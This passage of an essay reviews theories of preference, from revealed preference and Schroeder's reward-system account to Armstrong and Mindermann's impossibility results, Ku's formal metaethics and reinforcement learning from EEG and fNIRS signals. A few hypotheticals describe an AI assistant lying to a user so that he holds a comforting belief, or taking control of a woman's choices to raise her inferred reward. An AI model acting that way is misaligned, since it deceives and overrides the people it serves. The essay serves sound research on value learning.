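*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) gives the fullest defence of preferences as real mental states. It separates two claims that the phrase "revealed preference" tends to blur. The first is that economists should use only choices as evidence, and the second is that choices are all there is for a theory to be about. An economist could accept the first and reject the second, because theories are often about more than the evidence for them. Archaeologists, for example, use pots and pans as evidence of how people lived.

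Dietrich and List's main argument is that scientists normally accept, at least provisionally, that whatever their best theories require is real. Physicists believe in electrons for this reason. The best theories of economic decisions require something that plays the role of a preference and something that plays the role of a belief, so economists should treat these as real too, unless they have reasons to doubt the theories.

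In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest can have a large, medium or small apple, and takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, he takes the small one. No ranking of apples fits both choices, because he first took the medium apple over the small one and then the small one over the medium. The obvious explanation is that he likes big apples but thinks it rude to take the biggest. He might instead be seeking his host's approval, or following a rule he would drop if he were alone. All of these explanations could fit the same choices, but they would lead us to expect different answers if we asked him why, and perhaps different choices at his next dinner.

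A brain scan might help here as well. Dietrich and List see no reason to exclude it as evidence, though they consider it fallible, like what the guest says about himself. But they don't think neuroscience could replace talk of preferences. We can explain why a cat turns up in the kitchen when its owner is preparing food by saying it wants to eat and believes there is food there. If it smells food in the living room instead, we can predict it will go there. Someone explaining the cat's movements neuron by neuron would have to start again for the living room, and would miss what the two cases have in common. Many different patterns of neural activity could also amount to the same desire.

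The weak point of this argument is the condition that economists have no reason to doubt their theories. If Hayden and Niv are right that people often choose without assigning values to their options, the best theory of those choices may not contain a ranking of options, and the argument would then give us no reason to believe in one. Dietrich and List allow for this, since they think only research can show what form the best theory will take.

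It is also unclear how much of a theory to take at face value. Suppose a utility function gives tea 10, coffee 6 and water 0. Doubling each number and adding 5 gives 25, 17 and 5. Both versions predict the same choices, even when the options are gambles:

| Option | Average utility, first version | Average utility, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee for certain | 6 | 17 |
| Coin flip between tea and water | 5 | 15 |

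Dietrich and List say that most economists would consider it meaningless to ask which version is correct. A person could therefore have a real preference for tea even if there is no fact about how many times better she finds it. Neuroscientists who look for a fixed scale of value in the brain are looking for more than this theory requires.

### A part of the reward system

Desires usually move people to act, make them pleased or disappointed, and determine what counts as a reward when the brain learns. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder argues that to desire something is for the brain to treat it as a reward in learning, and that action and pleasure are the usual effects. On this view, a father wants his daughter's team to win if his brain treats the news of a win as a reward. In humans, this means that the news contributes to a learning signal carried by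 dopamine, so Schroeder locates desires in the brain's reward system.

Schroeder's best argument is that the reward system influences both movement and feeling, so it can explain why the two usually go together. Similarly, chemists discovered that water's many familiar properties come from its being H₂O. The theory also explains how someone can want something without being able to act on it. If Schroeder is right, we could observe desires directly with an instrument that tracked the reward system closely enough. fMRI falls far short of this because it doesn't measure dopamine.

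Even a perfect measurement of dopamine would be easy to misread. In the standard account of learning, the dopamine signal reflects surprise:

signal = reward received − reward expected

Suppose a man gets the coffee he loves every morning. It is worth 10 to him and he expects 10, so the signal is zero. Then he finds a coin on the pavement. It is worth only 2 to him, but he expected nothing, so the signal is 2. An observer who equated the signal with desire would conclude that he cares more about the coin than the coffee. Schroeder can answer that the desire is whatever gives the coffee its value of 10, before the expected value is subtracted. But the observer would have to find that earlier step, which could be almost anywhere the brain represents coffee.

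Berridge's experiments on rats give mixed support to Schroeder's theory. Rats without dopamine stopped pursuing anything, as we would expect if they had lost their desires. But they still licked their lips at sugar, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pleasure depends on desire. Berridge also thinks that dopamine mainly produces urges, whereas Schroeder's theory requires it to be a learning signal.

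### The best interpretation of a person

A man who carries an umbrella on a bright morning may expect rain and want to stay dry, or he may expect sun and want shade. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can't settle what someone wants separately from what he believes. We have to assign his desires, his beliefs and the meanings of his words together, in a way that treats him as mostly reasonable and mostly right about his surroundings. On this view, a preference is part of the interpretation that makes the best sense of everything the person says and does.

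Daniel Dennett defends a similar view with a story about Martians who can predict every physical movement on Earth, including those of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares by phone. But the stockbroker could have placed the same order by email or in other words, with the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see what these alternatives have in common, they are missing a real pattern, and we need beliefs and desires to describe it. This is the best reason to think that even a complete list of neural events could leave out what someone wants.

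On this view, a brain scan is one input among many. David Lewis's version gives it the largest role. His interpreter starts with all the physical facts about a person, including facts about the brain, and looks for the beliefs and desires that fit them best. Brain activity that suggested fear of sunburn would support the explanation that a man uses his umbrella for shade, but the interpreter might overrule that evidence if the man folded up the umbrella whenever the sun came out.

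Two interpretations might fit a person's behaviour equally well. Dennett accepts that there may then be no fact about which is correct, even if the person feels sure what she wants. Ned Block raised another difficulty by imagining a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table its programmers wrote in advance. We could interpret its replies as showing beliefs and wishes, but it seems to have none. If that is right, whether a system has beliefs and wishes depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as how sensible the behaviour looks, so we would have to look inside.

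### The same brain, a different desire

In 1975, Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Nobody on either planet knows any chemistry yet, and a man on Earth has a double there whose brain is in the same state as his. (Brains contain water, so the match can't be perfect, but the argument would work with a substance that brains don't contain.) Putnam argued that the two men mean different things by "water", and Tyler Burge and others extended the point to thoughts. On this view, when the men are thirsty, the one on Earth wants H₂O and his double wants XYZ. Their brain scans would be identical, so a scan alone couldn't show which one a man wants.

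The same thing can happen without a second planet. Two women with identical brains could each want back the ring her mother wore, and they would want different rings. Which ring each woman wants depends on who her mother was and what her mother wore, and a scan of the daughter's brain contains only her memories of those facts.

Some philosophers reply that the doubles share a desire in a narrower sense, because both want "the clear liquid in the rivers around here". Knowing this shared desire is enough to predict that both will walk to the nearest river, but not to give them what they want. Similarly, the woman who wants her mother's ring would not get what she wants from a jeweller's copy, even if she never noticed the difference.

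The snack experiments avoid this problem because the decoder only detects a response, and the researchers, who know which snack is on the screen, supply what the response is about. Schroeder faces a similar problem. A burst of dopamine could follow a win by a daughter's team or a good cup of coffee, so he also needs a theory of how the brain comes to represent one thing and not another. Dietrich and List can accept the point more easily, because they claim only that the physical facts about the world, not the brain alone, determine what a person wants.

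### Wanting things that may not exist

An observer who knows a person's surroundings can work out which ring she wants, because the ring exists. In 2020, the alignment researcher John Wentworth described a harder case, which he called the *pointers problem*. People care about things in their own model of the world, most of which they never observe directly, such as whether a friend is happy. These are *latent variables*, parts of a model that a person infers from what she can observe. An AI system has its own model, made of different variables. To act on a person's values, it has to find what each variable in her model corresponds to in its own, and some may have no counterpart.

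Suppose a man pays for ceremonies so that his dead father's spirit will be at peace. Peace is worth 100 to him and unrest is worth 0, and he believes that a ceremony raises the chance of peace from 30% to 80%. The ceremony is therefore worth

100 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 50

to him. Suppose also that there are no spirits, and that a perfect scan tells his AI assistant all of these numbers. The assistant's own model has no variable for the father's peace, so it can't work out how well any plan would achieve it.

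It could give the ceremony a value of zero, and perhaps advise him to stop paying. It could aim for him to believe that his father is at peace, but the easiest way to do that might be to lie to him. Or it could estimate what he would care about if he stopped believing in spirits. He might want to honour his father's memory, or he might decide that the ceremonies had been a waste of money. His choice could depend on how he lost the belief.

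Many false beliefs are easier to deal with. Patients once wanted doctors to balance their humours, the four fluids thought to govern health. No such balance existed, but they wanted it for the sake of their health, which a modern doctor can aim for directly. De Font-Reaulx's method of tracing a value back to something more basic works well here. It doesn't help with the father's spirit if the man cares about its peace for its own sake.

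The problem extends beyond preferences about the supernatural. Someone may care about eating "natural" food or paying a "fair" price, but there may be no single property in the world that either word refers to. A decoder could then recover her model of the world with complete accuracy and still not tell us what would count as satisfying her preference.

### Preferences that never show

Someone may wish that his brother had had a happier childhood. He can't act on this wish, because the past is fixed, and he may never mention it. But he would probably say so if asked, so most of these thinkers could accept that he has the preference. They disagree about whether someone can have a preference that would not show under any circumstances.

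For Gul and Pesendorfer, a preference summarizes choices, so a preference with no choice to summarize could not exist. Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, argues that even standard economics doesn't fit this rule, because some of its content can't be revealed by any general method of offering people choices. Dietrich and List allow that something unobservable can exist, but they would want at least indirect evidence before believing in it.

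Schroeder's theory leaves the most room for hidden preferences. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined creatures rooted to the ground who watch the sky and hope for sun, but cannot act and have no tendency even to try. If their brains treated sunshine as a reward, Schroeder would say they wanted it. Davidson and Dennett would struggle to agree because, on their accounts, we attribute desires to make sense of behaviour. Lewis is an exception among the interpreters. He thought a man could be in pain without any of the usual causes or effects, if the man was in the state that normally plays the role of pain in other people. Lewis could say the same about desire.

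That lets a researcher study someone who can't respond by finding out what a brain state normally does in people who can, and assuming that it is the same in her. This assumption is easier to make for pain than for a wish to stop treatment, which depends on more beliefs and varies more from person to person.

In a few cases, researchers have been able to question patients who seemed unresponsive. In 2010, Martin Monti and colleagues scanned a man whom doctors had diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. They told him to imagine playing tennis for "yes" and walking around his home for "no", and he answered five of six questions about his life correctly. He was following their instructions and using the scanner to reply, so the researchers were not decoding what he knew or wanted from activity he was unaware of producing. Even on Davidson's view, his replies could be interpreted.

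## Would complete knowledge of a brain settle what its owner wants?

Monti and colleagues could check their patient's answers against facts about his life. If they had asked whether he wanted to go on living, they would have had nothing to check his answer against, and would have had to assume that it reflected what he wanted rather than the opposite. We make assumptions like this about other people all the time, usually without noticing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behaviour can replace these assumptions. Their theorems don't cover brains, so whether a complete brain scan could replace them needs a separate argument.

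### Three explanations for one slice of cake

Armstrong and Mindermann describe behaviour as a planner applied to a reward function. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner p, with all its biases, takes a reward function and returns a *policy*, π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation:

p(R) = π

The observer in this set-up knows her whole policy, so he can already predict everything she will do and would learn nothing by watching her longer. He has to work out p and R.

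Suppose a woman picks cake over salad whenever she has the choice. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward |
| Anti-rational salad-lover | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Picks cake whatever the rewards are |

An assistant trying to please her should bring cake in the first case and salad in the second, and in the third it wouldn't matter. Asking her doesn't help, because answering is also an action. If the salad-lover most wants to tell the truth, her planner will make her say she loves cake.

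In general, for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return that policy. A complete record of someone's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

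The ambiguities researchers already knew about in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Doubling every reward, for example, changes nothing that matters. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch a rational person in enough different environments. More observation can't remove this one, because the policy already specifies what the person does in every situation.

It can also lead to bad outcomes. *Regret* is the difference between the best reward the woman could have had and the one she gets. If the assistant orders cake when cake is worth −1 to her and salad is worth 1, the regret is 2, the largest possible. If it tosses a coin instead, she gets 0 on average and the regret is 1. No strategy can guarantee a regret of less than half the maximum for every possible reward function. Results like this are called *no-free-lunch theorems*, because they show that no method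 does well without assumptions.

Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved the regret result for a closely related problem in 2017, so one of the published reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient* (2018) advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasize that result less and their argument about simplicity more.

### Why not choose the simplest explanation?

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This rule, Occam's razor, is how people normally get around no-free-lunch theorems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

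If a planner and reward function fit the woman's behaviour, running the planner on the reward function gives her policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a program for the policy needs only a few more instructions to become any of the three explanations in the table. The creature of habit needs "ignore the rewards and follow the policy". The cake-lover needs "give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then pick the action with the highest reward". The salad-lover needs the same instructions as the cake-lover, with two minus signs added. All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.

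The minus signs work on any other explanation too. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

So every explanation has a counterpart in which the person wants the exact opposite and her planner always works against her goals. The two explanations differ only slightly in length.

We would probably consider it reasonable to say that she likes cake, cares about her health, and sometimes gives in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this kind of explanation is much more complex than the three in the table, because it has to specify how far each of her choices falls short of what she wants. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, can change how much they will pay for something. A reasonable explanation would have to include how strong this effect is for her and why it seems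 stronger for chocolate than for wine. We would also have to choose between conflicting judgments, since Americans and Indians tend to explain the same behaviour differently, and people can change their minds about which choice in a gamble is rational.

This last step is a conjecture, supported by examples. The earlier steps are proofs, but they assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is written as the symbol 0, which would make it the simplest. The reviewer who doubted the novelty of the regret result also thought the complexity claim needed more support, but found it convincing after the authors replied.

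Critics have objected that a reasonable explanation can be complicated and still be the shortest available. If the woman's brain represents what she wants and then plans imperfectly, the shortest program for her behaviour might do the same. Even the program that describes her as a creature of habit would then contain her real preferences, plus a few instructions to ignore them. The proofs don't rule this out. But the objection depends on the brain being divided into something like a planner and a reward function, and Hayden and Niv's doubts about values in the brain make that less certain.

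The mirror image also remains a problem. A common version of Occam's razor halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit in its program. If the mirror image were 20 bits longer, this rule would favour the original by about a million to one. But depending on the programming language, the mirror image could just as well be 20 bits shorter, and the rule would then favour it by the same odds.

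Physicists can ignore the choice between theories that make identical predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by Armstrong, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No test could distinguish the two theories, and an engineer could use either. The choice matters for preferences, because two accounts of what a person wants can predict exactly the same behavior from her and still lead an AI system that acts on them to do opposite things.

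### What does looking inside add?

In the theorems, the planner is just a rule that maps rewards to actions, regardless of how the brain carries it out. Two people could behave identically for different reasons, and a brain scan might show each person's reason. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and give an example.

Alice is playing poker against Bob. Given the cards on the table, her hand beats 989 of the 990 hands he could hold. But Bob has been playing very confidently, which suggests that he has the one hand that beats hers. Alice calls, which means she stays in and they compare hands. She may want to win money and be judging her chances from the cards. Or she may want to lose so that Bob will like her, and be convinced by his confidence that he has the better hand. In this situation, her two possible reward functions are exact opposites, and both lead her to call.

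An observer could tell what she wanted by seeing which of two algorithms she was using. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. This works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is her estimate of that. Neurons don't have labels, as variables in a program can, so the observer would have to work out what the quantity represents.

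Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, extends the argument to internals by distinguishing three kinds of knowledge. *Black-box* knowledge is knowledge of what someone would do in any situation. *White-box* knowledge adds the mechanism, which for a brain would mean every neuron and connection and how they work. *Structured white-box* knowledge also includes labels that say which parts are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions. Complete knowledge at one level doesn't give us the next, because many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour and we can label the same mechanism in many ways.

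Suppose another woman picks salad when she is rested and cake when she is tired, and neuroscientists have worked out every step of how she does it. Her brain calculates

score for cake = taste − k × harm to health

and she takes the cake if the score is above zero. Taste is 6 and harm is 5. When she is rested, k is 2 and the score is 6 − 10 = −4. When she is tired, k falls to 0.5 and the score is 6 − 2.5 = 3.5.

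We could say that she really gives her health a weight of 2, and that tiredness causes errors. She would then want salad even when she is reaching for cake. We could instead say that the real weight is 0.5, and that when she is rested she has enough energy to worry too much about her body weight. Or we could say that her preferences change with her energy and that she never makes a mistake. All three accounts describe the same neurons and predict the same choices, so we couldn't choose between them by scanning her again.

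The brain data are still useful because they show that tiredness changes how much weight she gives to health, rather than how good cake tastes to her. That makes it easier to ask her which weight she endorses. But this argument about labels is weaker than a theorem. It shows that a mechanism doesn't come with labels, but some labellings may still be better than others.

Armstrong points out that if labels are only names, we can give any part of the mechanism a silly one, such as "tuna". Less obviously, we could label almost the whole brain as the action selector and treat beliefs and preferences as thin wires leading into it. This labelling gives us the creature of habit again, and it is simpler than a reasonable one because we don't have to say where most of the boundaries are.

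A commenter on Armstrong's post gives a reason to expect more from a good model, much like Dietrich and List's point about the cat and its food. Someone who knows that each ice hockey team wants to score in the other's net can predict how the players will move when the teams switch ends. If attributing preferences to people makes them easier to predict, an AI system may come to do it too. Armstrong replies that this seems simple to us because we instinctively understand other minds, and he thinks researchers need to find out whether it would be simple for a system without that instinct. Hockey also has unusually clear goals, and knowing that a team wants to win doesn't tell us whether a player who took a foolish penalty wanted revenge or lost his temper.

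### Choosing a plausible planner

Researchers know a good deal about human brains, so they don't have to treat every planner as equally likely. For example, a chess player may make a move that loses the game 15 moves later. Her behaviour alone is compatible with her wanting to lose, but people can keep only a few things in mind at once, so she almost certainly didn't foresee the loss. This is evidence that she didn't lose on purpose, though it relies on the assumption that people choose moves for the consequences they foresee.

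Studying how a brain developed could also help. If neuroscientists followed a child as she learned to like cake, they might find that sugar strengthened the connections that had led her to eat it. To conclude that she wants cake, they would have to assume that strengthening a behaviour is evidence of wanting it. Robinson and Berridge's account of addiction casts doubt on this assumption, because a drug can strengthen the urge to take it without becoming any more pleasant.

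Evolution gives a reason to expect planners that work reasonably well with limited time and energy. Some apparent biases may be sensible shortcuts for our ancestors' conditions, and a strong appetite for sugar made sense when sugar was scarce. But natural selection acts on what animals do, so by itself it can't distinguish a rational cake-lover from an anti-rational salad-lover who eats the same things. Armstrong and Mindermann also object that appealing to evolution assumes our goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false. For example, people who use contraception aren't mistaken about what they want.

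Another source of evidence is how long people take to choose. In 2021, the economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer showed that response times can sometimes identify a preference that choices alone can't. Suppose that how much a woman wants each dish varies from moment to moment. On 60% of occasions she wants cake more, by 1 point, and on the other 40% she wants salad more, by 3. She usually picks cake, but on average she prefers salad:

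0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

Someone who saw only her choices would probably get this wrong. But people usually decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. If a difference of 3 points takes her one second and a difference of 1 point takes two, all of her fastest choices will be for salad.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues proved that if she has chosen cake more often than salad by every point in time, her average preference must favour cake, however her wants vary around that average. Here salad is ahead after one second and cake is ahead after two, so the test is inconclusive.

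The proof assumes that a stronger momentary preference always leads to a faster choice, and that she picks whatever she wants more at that moment. It therefore can't rule out an anti-rational woman who has the opposite wants and always picks what she wants less. Her preferences would be just as strong, so she would make the same choices at the same speeds. The test also measures wanting at the moment of choice, so a smoker's quick decision may reflect only a craving or a habit.

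*Inverse rational control* combines behaviour with neural recordings. Zhengwei Wu, Xaq Pitkow and colleagues presented it in 2020 as a way to infer what an animal believes about its surroundings and how much of an effort it finds different actions. Suppose an animal can press a button to check a box for food worth 10 points. It presses when the probability of food, multiplied by 10, is greater than the effort of pressing, measured in the same points. If it waits 20 seconds between presses, it may think the probability rises by 2 percentage points a second and find pressing rather tiring, with an effort of 4 points. Or it may think the probability rises by only 1 percentage point a second and find pressing easier, with an effort of 2 points.

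A new situation can separate the two. If a light makes each animal 30% sure there is food, pressing is worth 3 points on average. The animal that finds pressing easy will press, and the other won't. Inverse rational control searches for the combination of beliefs and costs that best explains a long series of such choices. Researchers can then look for neural activity that follows the inferred beliefs and check whether it changes over time and guides actions as the model predicts.

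Wu, Pitkow and colleagues tested the method on an artificial neural network they had trained to look for food in two boxes. They recovered the network's beliefs from its behaviour and then found them in its internal activity. This is encouraging because it links an explanation of behaviour to a mechanism researchers can inspect. But the method assumes that its subject acts rationally given its own beliefs and costs, even if those beliefs are false. It has no place for giving in to temptation, so a woman who ate cake and regretted it would have to be mistaken about the cake or find salad a lot of trouble. Finding the inferred beliefs in her brain would support the model, but it wouldn't show that the model's costs were things she really minded rather than habits.

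### Telling mistakes from preferences

Each of these methods needs a theory of how people go wrong. The usual theory in inverse reinforcement learning is that people choose better options more often but make random errors:

P(cake) = e^R(cake) / (e^R(cake) + e^R(salad))

If a woman picks cake 90% of the time, this formula implies that cake is worth about 2.2 points more to her than salad. More data would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong if she usually gives in to a temptation she regrets.

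The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes the same point with what he calls the *easy goal inference problem*. The problem is to find a reasonable approximation of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table showing what she would do after any sequence of observations. Despite the name, he considers it wide open. Ordinary AI methods can't solve it, because they reward a model for being accurate, and a perfectly accurate model of a person would only imitate her. To do better than she does, an AI system needs a model of her errors so that it can leave them out, and Christiano calls this model "the main affair".

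Simple models of error can work well enough for narrow tasks. If a driver takes a wrong turn on the way to work, we can safely assume that she wanted to get there. Christiano doubts that such models would be enough for designing a city or running a company, where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. He thinks enough progress in cognitive science might provide an answer, but he expects that we would instead learn that our question wasn't well defined.

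A reader's comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a man who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. An AI system might infer that he doesn't really want coffee and only drinks it because he can't wake up without it. It might also infer that his mistake is not trying heroin, because if he tried it he would go on to act as if he wanted it. These two theories of error lead to very different conclusions about what he wants, but each can fit everything he does. Most of us immediately reject the second because of what we already believe about addiction.

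Armstrong and Mindermann are still hopeful. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and hope that researchers can find a small set and infer the rest from data. In his later post, Armstrong suggests several that could help with labelling a brain. For example, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, and a sudden change in them often comes with a personal crisis. A part of the brain that changed completely every time someone read a weather forecast would therefore be a poor candidate for their preferences. But someone has to give the AI system these assumptions, and people who disagree about what is rational may want to give it different ones.

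Even the right planner and reward function might leave out the value a person places on making her own decisions. Suppose an AI system correctly infers that a woman wants salad and keeps choosing cake by mistake. It would increase her reward by taking control of her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their framework doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination. The system could include a reward for letting her make her own decisions, but it would then have to infer how much she valued that, and her behaviour would be as ambiguous about this as about cake.

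### Assembling preferences from fragments

Armstrong's own proposal is to build a utility function from *partial preferences* rather than look for one complete reward function in the brain. Partial preferences are comparisons that people make in their own mental models, such as "I'd rather be rich than poor", between two situations that differ in a single way. People also have preferences about their preferences, such as wishing they cared less about money. Armstrong would collect all these preferences, sort them by type, and combine them, with the higher-level ones changing how much the others count.

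Suppose a woman gives the taste of cake a weight of 3 and the healthiness of salad a weight of 2, so the total favours cake by 1. If she also wishes that her cravings counted for half as much, the weight of taste falls to 1.5 and the total favours salad by 0.5. The method takes her view of her cravings into account, which a method based on choices alone can't do, but someone has to decide how much that view should change the weights. If it had reduced the weight of taste by only a quarter, to 2.25, the total would still have favoured cake.

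The fragments sometimes conflict. *Toy model piece 1: partial preferences revisited* describes someone who thinks Australia's cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast. She would then prefer Melbourne to Sydney, Perth to Melbourne, Darwin to Perth and Sydney to Darwin. No utility function can give each of these cities a higher number than the one before, so the method would have to overrule at least one of her comparisons. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple imaginary agent and says that doing so suggested there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences.

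A sympathetic critique, *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, argues that the proposal has too many hand-designed parts. Researchers spent years building image-recognition systems from rules that people could understand, but larger models with far fewer such rules later worked better. The critique also suggests that most of the difficulty probably lies in the first step. To extract a partial preference, an AI system must already know which mental model the person was using and what its parts referred to, so it would need a good understanding of people before it could start. The critique presents preferences about how to reason as an even greater concern, because people often recommend principles that would be disastrous if anyone followed them.

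Human values belong to a particular level of description, above cells and below population statistics. According to the critique, a larger model that only has to predict what people do is likely to move towards a lower level, where it can predict more accurately. With complete brain data, it might model every neuron and never need the idea of wanting something. One commenter replies that this could be an advantage, since a system that understood cells could work out which arrangements of them satisfied a person's values. But it would still have to know what the person meant by those values. A woman who wants to stay healthy may be happy to replace her organs with better artificial ones, which would horrify a woman who wants to keep her body as it is. Until such organs exist, both women may make the same choices.

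The same commenter suggests that the system could find cases like this, where reasonable interpretations disagree, and ask about them. Asking would probably resolve many ordinary misunderstandings, but it works less well for questions people have never thought about, because their answers may be inconsistent or depend on the wording. Armstrong has since worked on *concept extrapolation*, which the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes as extending concepts sensibly to changed circumstances. Physicists had to do this with "mass" when they adopted special relativity. "Healthy" may need similar treatment if people start replacing their organs.

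### A definition for an unlimited computer

June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes unlimited computing power and full causal models of the world and of every adult human brain in it, then sets out in computer code how to derive values from those models.

The first step is to find the decision algorithm that a brain implements. This requires a translation, f, from brain states to states such as "wants cake and believes it is on the left". According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku's outline of the theory, the translation has to give the same result by two routes. We can let the brain change and then translate its new state, or translate its first state and then apply the decision algorithm:

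f(next brain state) = next step of the algorithm from f(brain state)

Many translations could pass this test, so Ku prefers algorithms that summarize the brain's workings compactly, explain as much as possible, have coherent beliefs, and choose actions that serve their own goals. These criteria deal with the cake puzzle by counting against both alternative interpretations. If the woman is an anti-rational salad-lover, her actions work against her goals, and interpreting her as a creature of habit explains too little.

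Ku's criteria are the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need. They are sensible, but we couldn't derive them from brain data alone. They also risk being too charitable. If the best translation is the one that makes someone as rational as possible, it may turn a real weakness for cake into a considered preference. Ku tries to correct for this by asking what a person would value if she made better decisions by her own standards. The method simulates many ways she could develop and gives more weight to those that meet her standards and keep her recognizably herself. It then combines the results for different people.

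In the discussion of the outline, one reader asks how to separate a person's rational values from distortions, since "one person's bias may be another person's taste". Ku answers that a change in someone's values is a distortion unless it comes from satisfying her own standards for deciding what to value. If a woman came to like salad because she had thought about her health, the change would not be a distortion. If she came to like it because a celebrity ate it, the change would be a distortion unless her standards allowed it. This definition gives her the final say rather than the programmer, but it assumes that her brain contains such standards and that they are clear enough to decide these cases. The rested and tired diner might have different standards at different times of day.

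Nobody can run the program because the time it would take grows absurdly fast, though Ku says that nearly all of it is computable in principle and that finite approximations could replace the rest. Ku had written automated tests for about 42% of its procedures, mostly the easier ones. The proposal is therefore best understood as a precise definition of what a practical method should approximate. This precision is useful because critics can point to the exact assumption they reject.

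After the presentation *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI*, one person described a thermostat with a metal strip that closes a switch when the room gets cold. The strip keeps the room warm if the switch runs a heater, but makes a cold room colder if it runs an air conditioner, so we would have to look outside the thermostat to know which temperature it was "trying" to reach. Ku replied that very simple systems refer only to their own sensations, whereas people can think about the causes of their sensations, and that a good model of the brain would show this.

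The critic then imagined a being that, like Dennett's Martians, could predict everything a person did from physics alone. Ku's method chooses the decision algorithm that best explains the brain, but such a being would not need a decision algorithm. The critic would instead ask the being to model people by their own standards for what counts as a belief or a desire. The being would then have to learn those standards, and different people might describe the same brain differently.

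## What has been gained by training AI systems on brain signals?

Engineers have been training robots and software on brain signals since at least 2010. These signals are much cruder than a complete model of a person's brain, which nobody can give an AI system. Simulated robots have learned some tasks faster this way, but in those cases the engineers already knew what they wanted the robots to do. There is much less evidence that brain signals can teach an AI system what people value.

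### Turning a brain response into a reward

Most of this work uses error-related potentials, the EEG responses that occur when a person sees a mistake. In 2010, Iñaki Iturrate and colleagues used EEG signals as rewards for a robot. Duo Xu and colleagues later used error-related potentials to help software agents learn simple games faster.

In the standard set-up, a person wearing an EEG cap watches the agent, and a decoder estimates the probability that she has just seen an error. The software then turns this probability into a reward. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, uses the formula

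reward = 1 − probability of an error

A movement that the decoder rates as 80% likely to be an error earns a reward of 0.2, and one rated as 10% likely earns 0.9. The software combines this reward with others from the task, such as a bonus for finishing or a penalty for hitting something. The agent then adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward.

The decoder doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose it only outputs "error" (a reward of 0) or "no error" (a reward of 1), and is right 65% of the time. Good movements will earn 0.65 on average and bad ones 0.35, so over hundreds of movements the agent can learn which are better. This only works if the decoder's mistakes are random. If people also produce the error response when a robot does something clever but unexpected, the agent will learn to avoid clever movements.

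Kim trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and carry it past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. The arm did better with the brain signal than with sparse rewards, which give feedback only occasionally. The brain signal often worked about as well as dense rewards, which engineers design by hand to give feedback throughout a task.

Kim suggests that brain signals could teach a robot how much space people like it to leave around objects. But Kim replayed EEG recordings from a public dataset while a simulated arm was learning. The 12 people in the dataset had watched a real robot make mistakes and never saw the simulated arm, so their recordings couldn't show how close to the cereal box they would have wanted it to go. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) also reports that a simulated arm learned faster with brain signals than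 with sparse rewards, though its success rate depended on how much weight the brain signal received.

Wearing an EEG cap throughout training is inconvenient, and an error response comes too late to prevent the error. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) presents a model that predicts people's EEG responses from images of driving scenes. These predictions form part of the reward for a self-driving agent. The model is much like the reward model in RLHF, but it predicts brain responses instead of ratings.

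### Watching a robot through a headband

A group at Tufts University tried something similar with fNIRS, which measures blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, June 2025) describes an experiment with 25 people aged 19 to 27. Participants wore a sensor on the forehead during tasks in three simulations: a robot arm moving a block, a spacecraft landing between flags, and Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird must fly through gaps between pipes. Each person did three or four tasks of 2 to 5 minutes, watching the software play in some and taking control themselves in others.

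People watched the software play well for a while and then sometimes begin to choose bad actions. The researchers labelled its performance partly by comparing its actions with those of ten programs already good at the task. They trained decoders to predict the labels from blood flow. The decoders did better than chance, but most struggled with new people and new tasks.

In November, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, gave a fuller analysis. They used the F1 score, which is high only if the decoder catches most of the bad moments and is usually right when it calls a moment bad. The scores below are averages:

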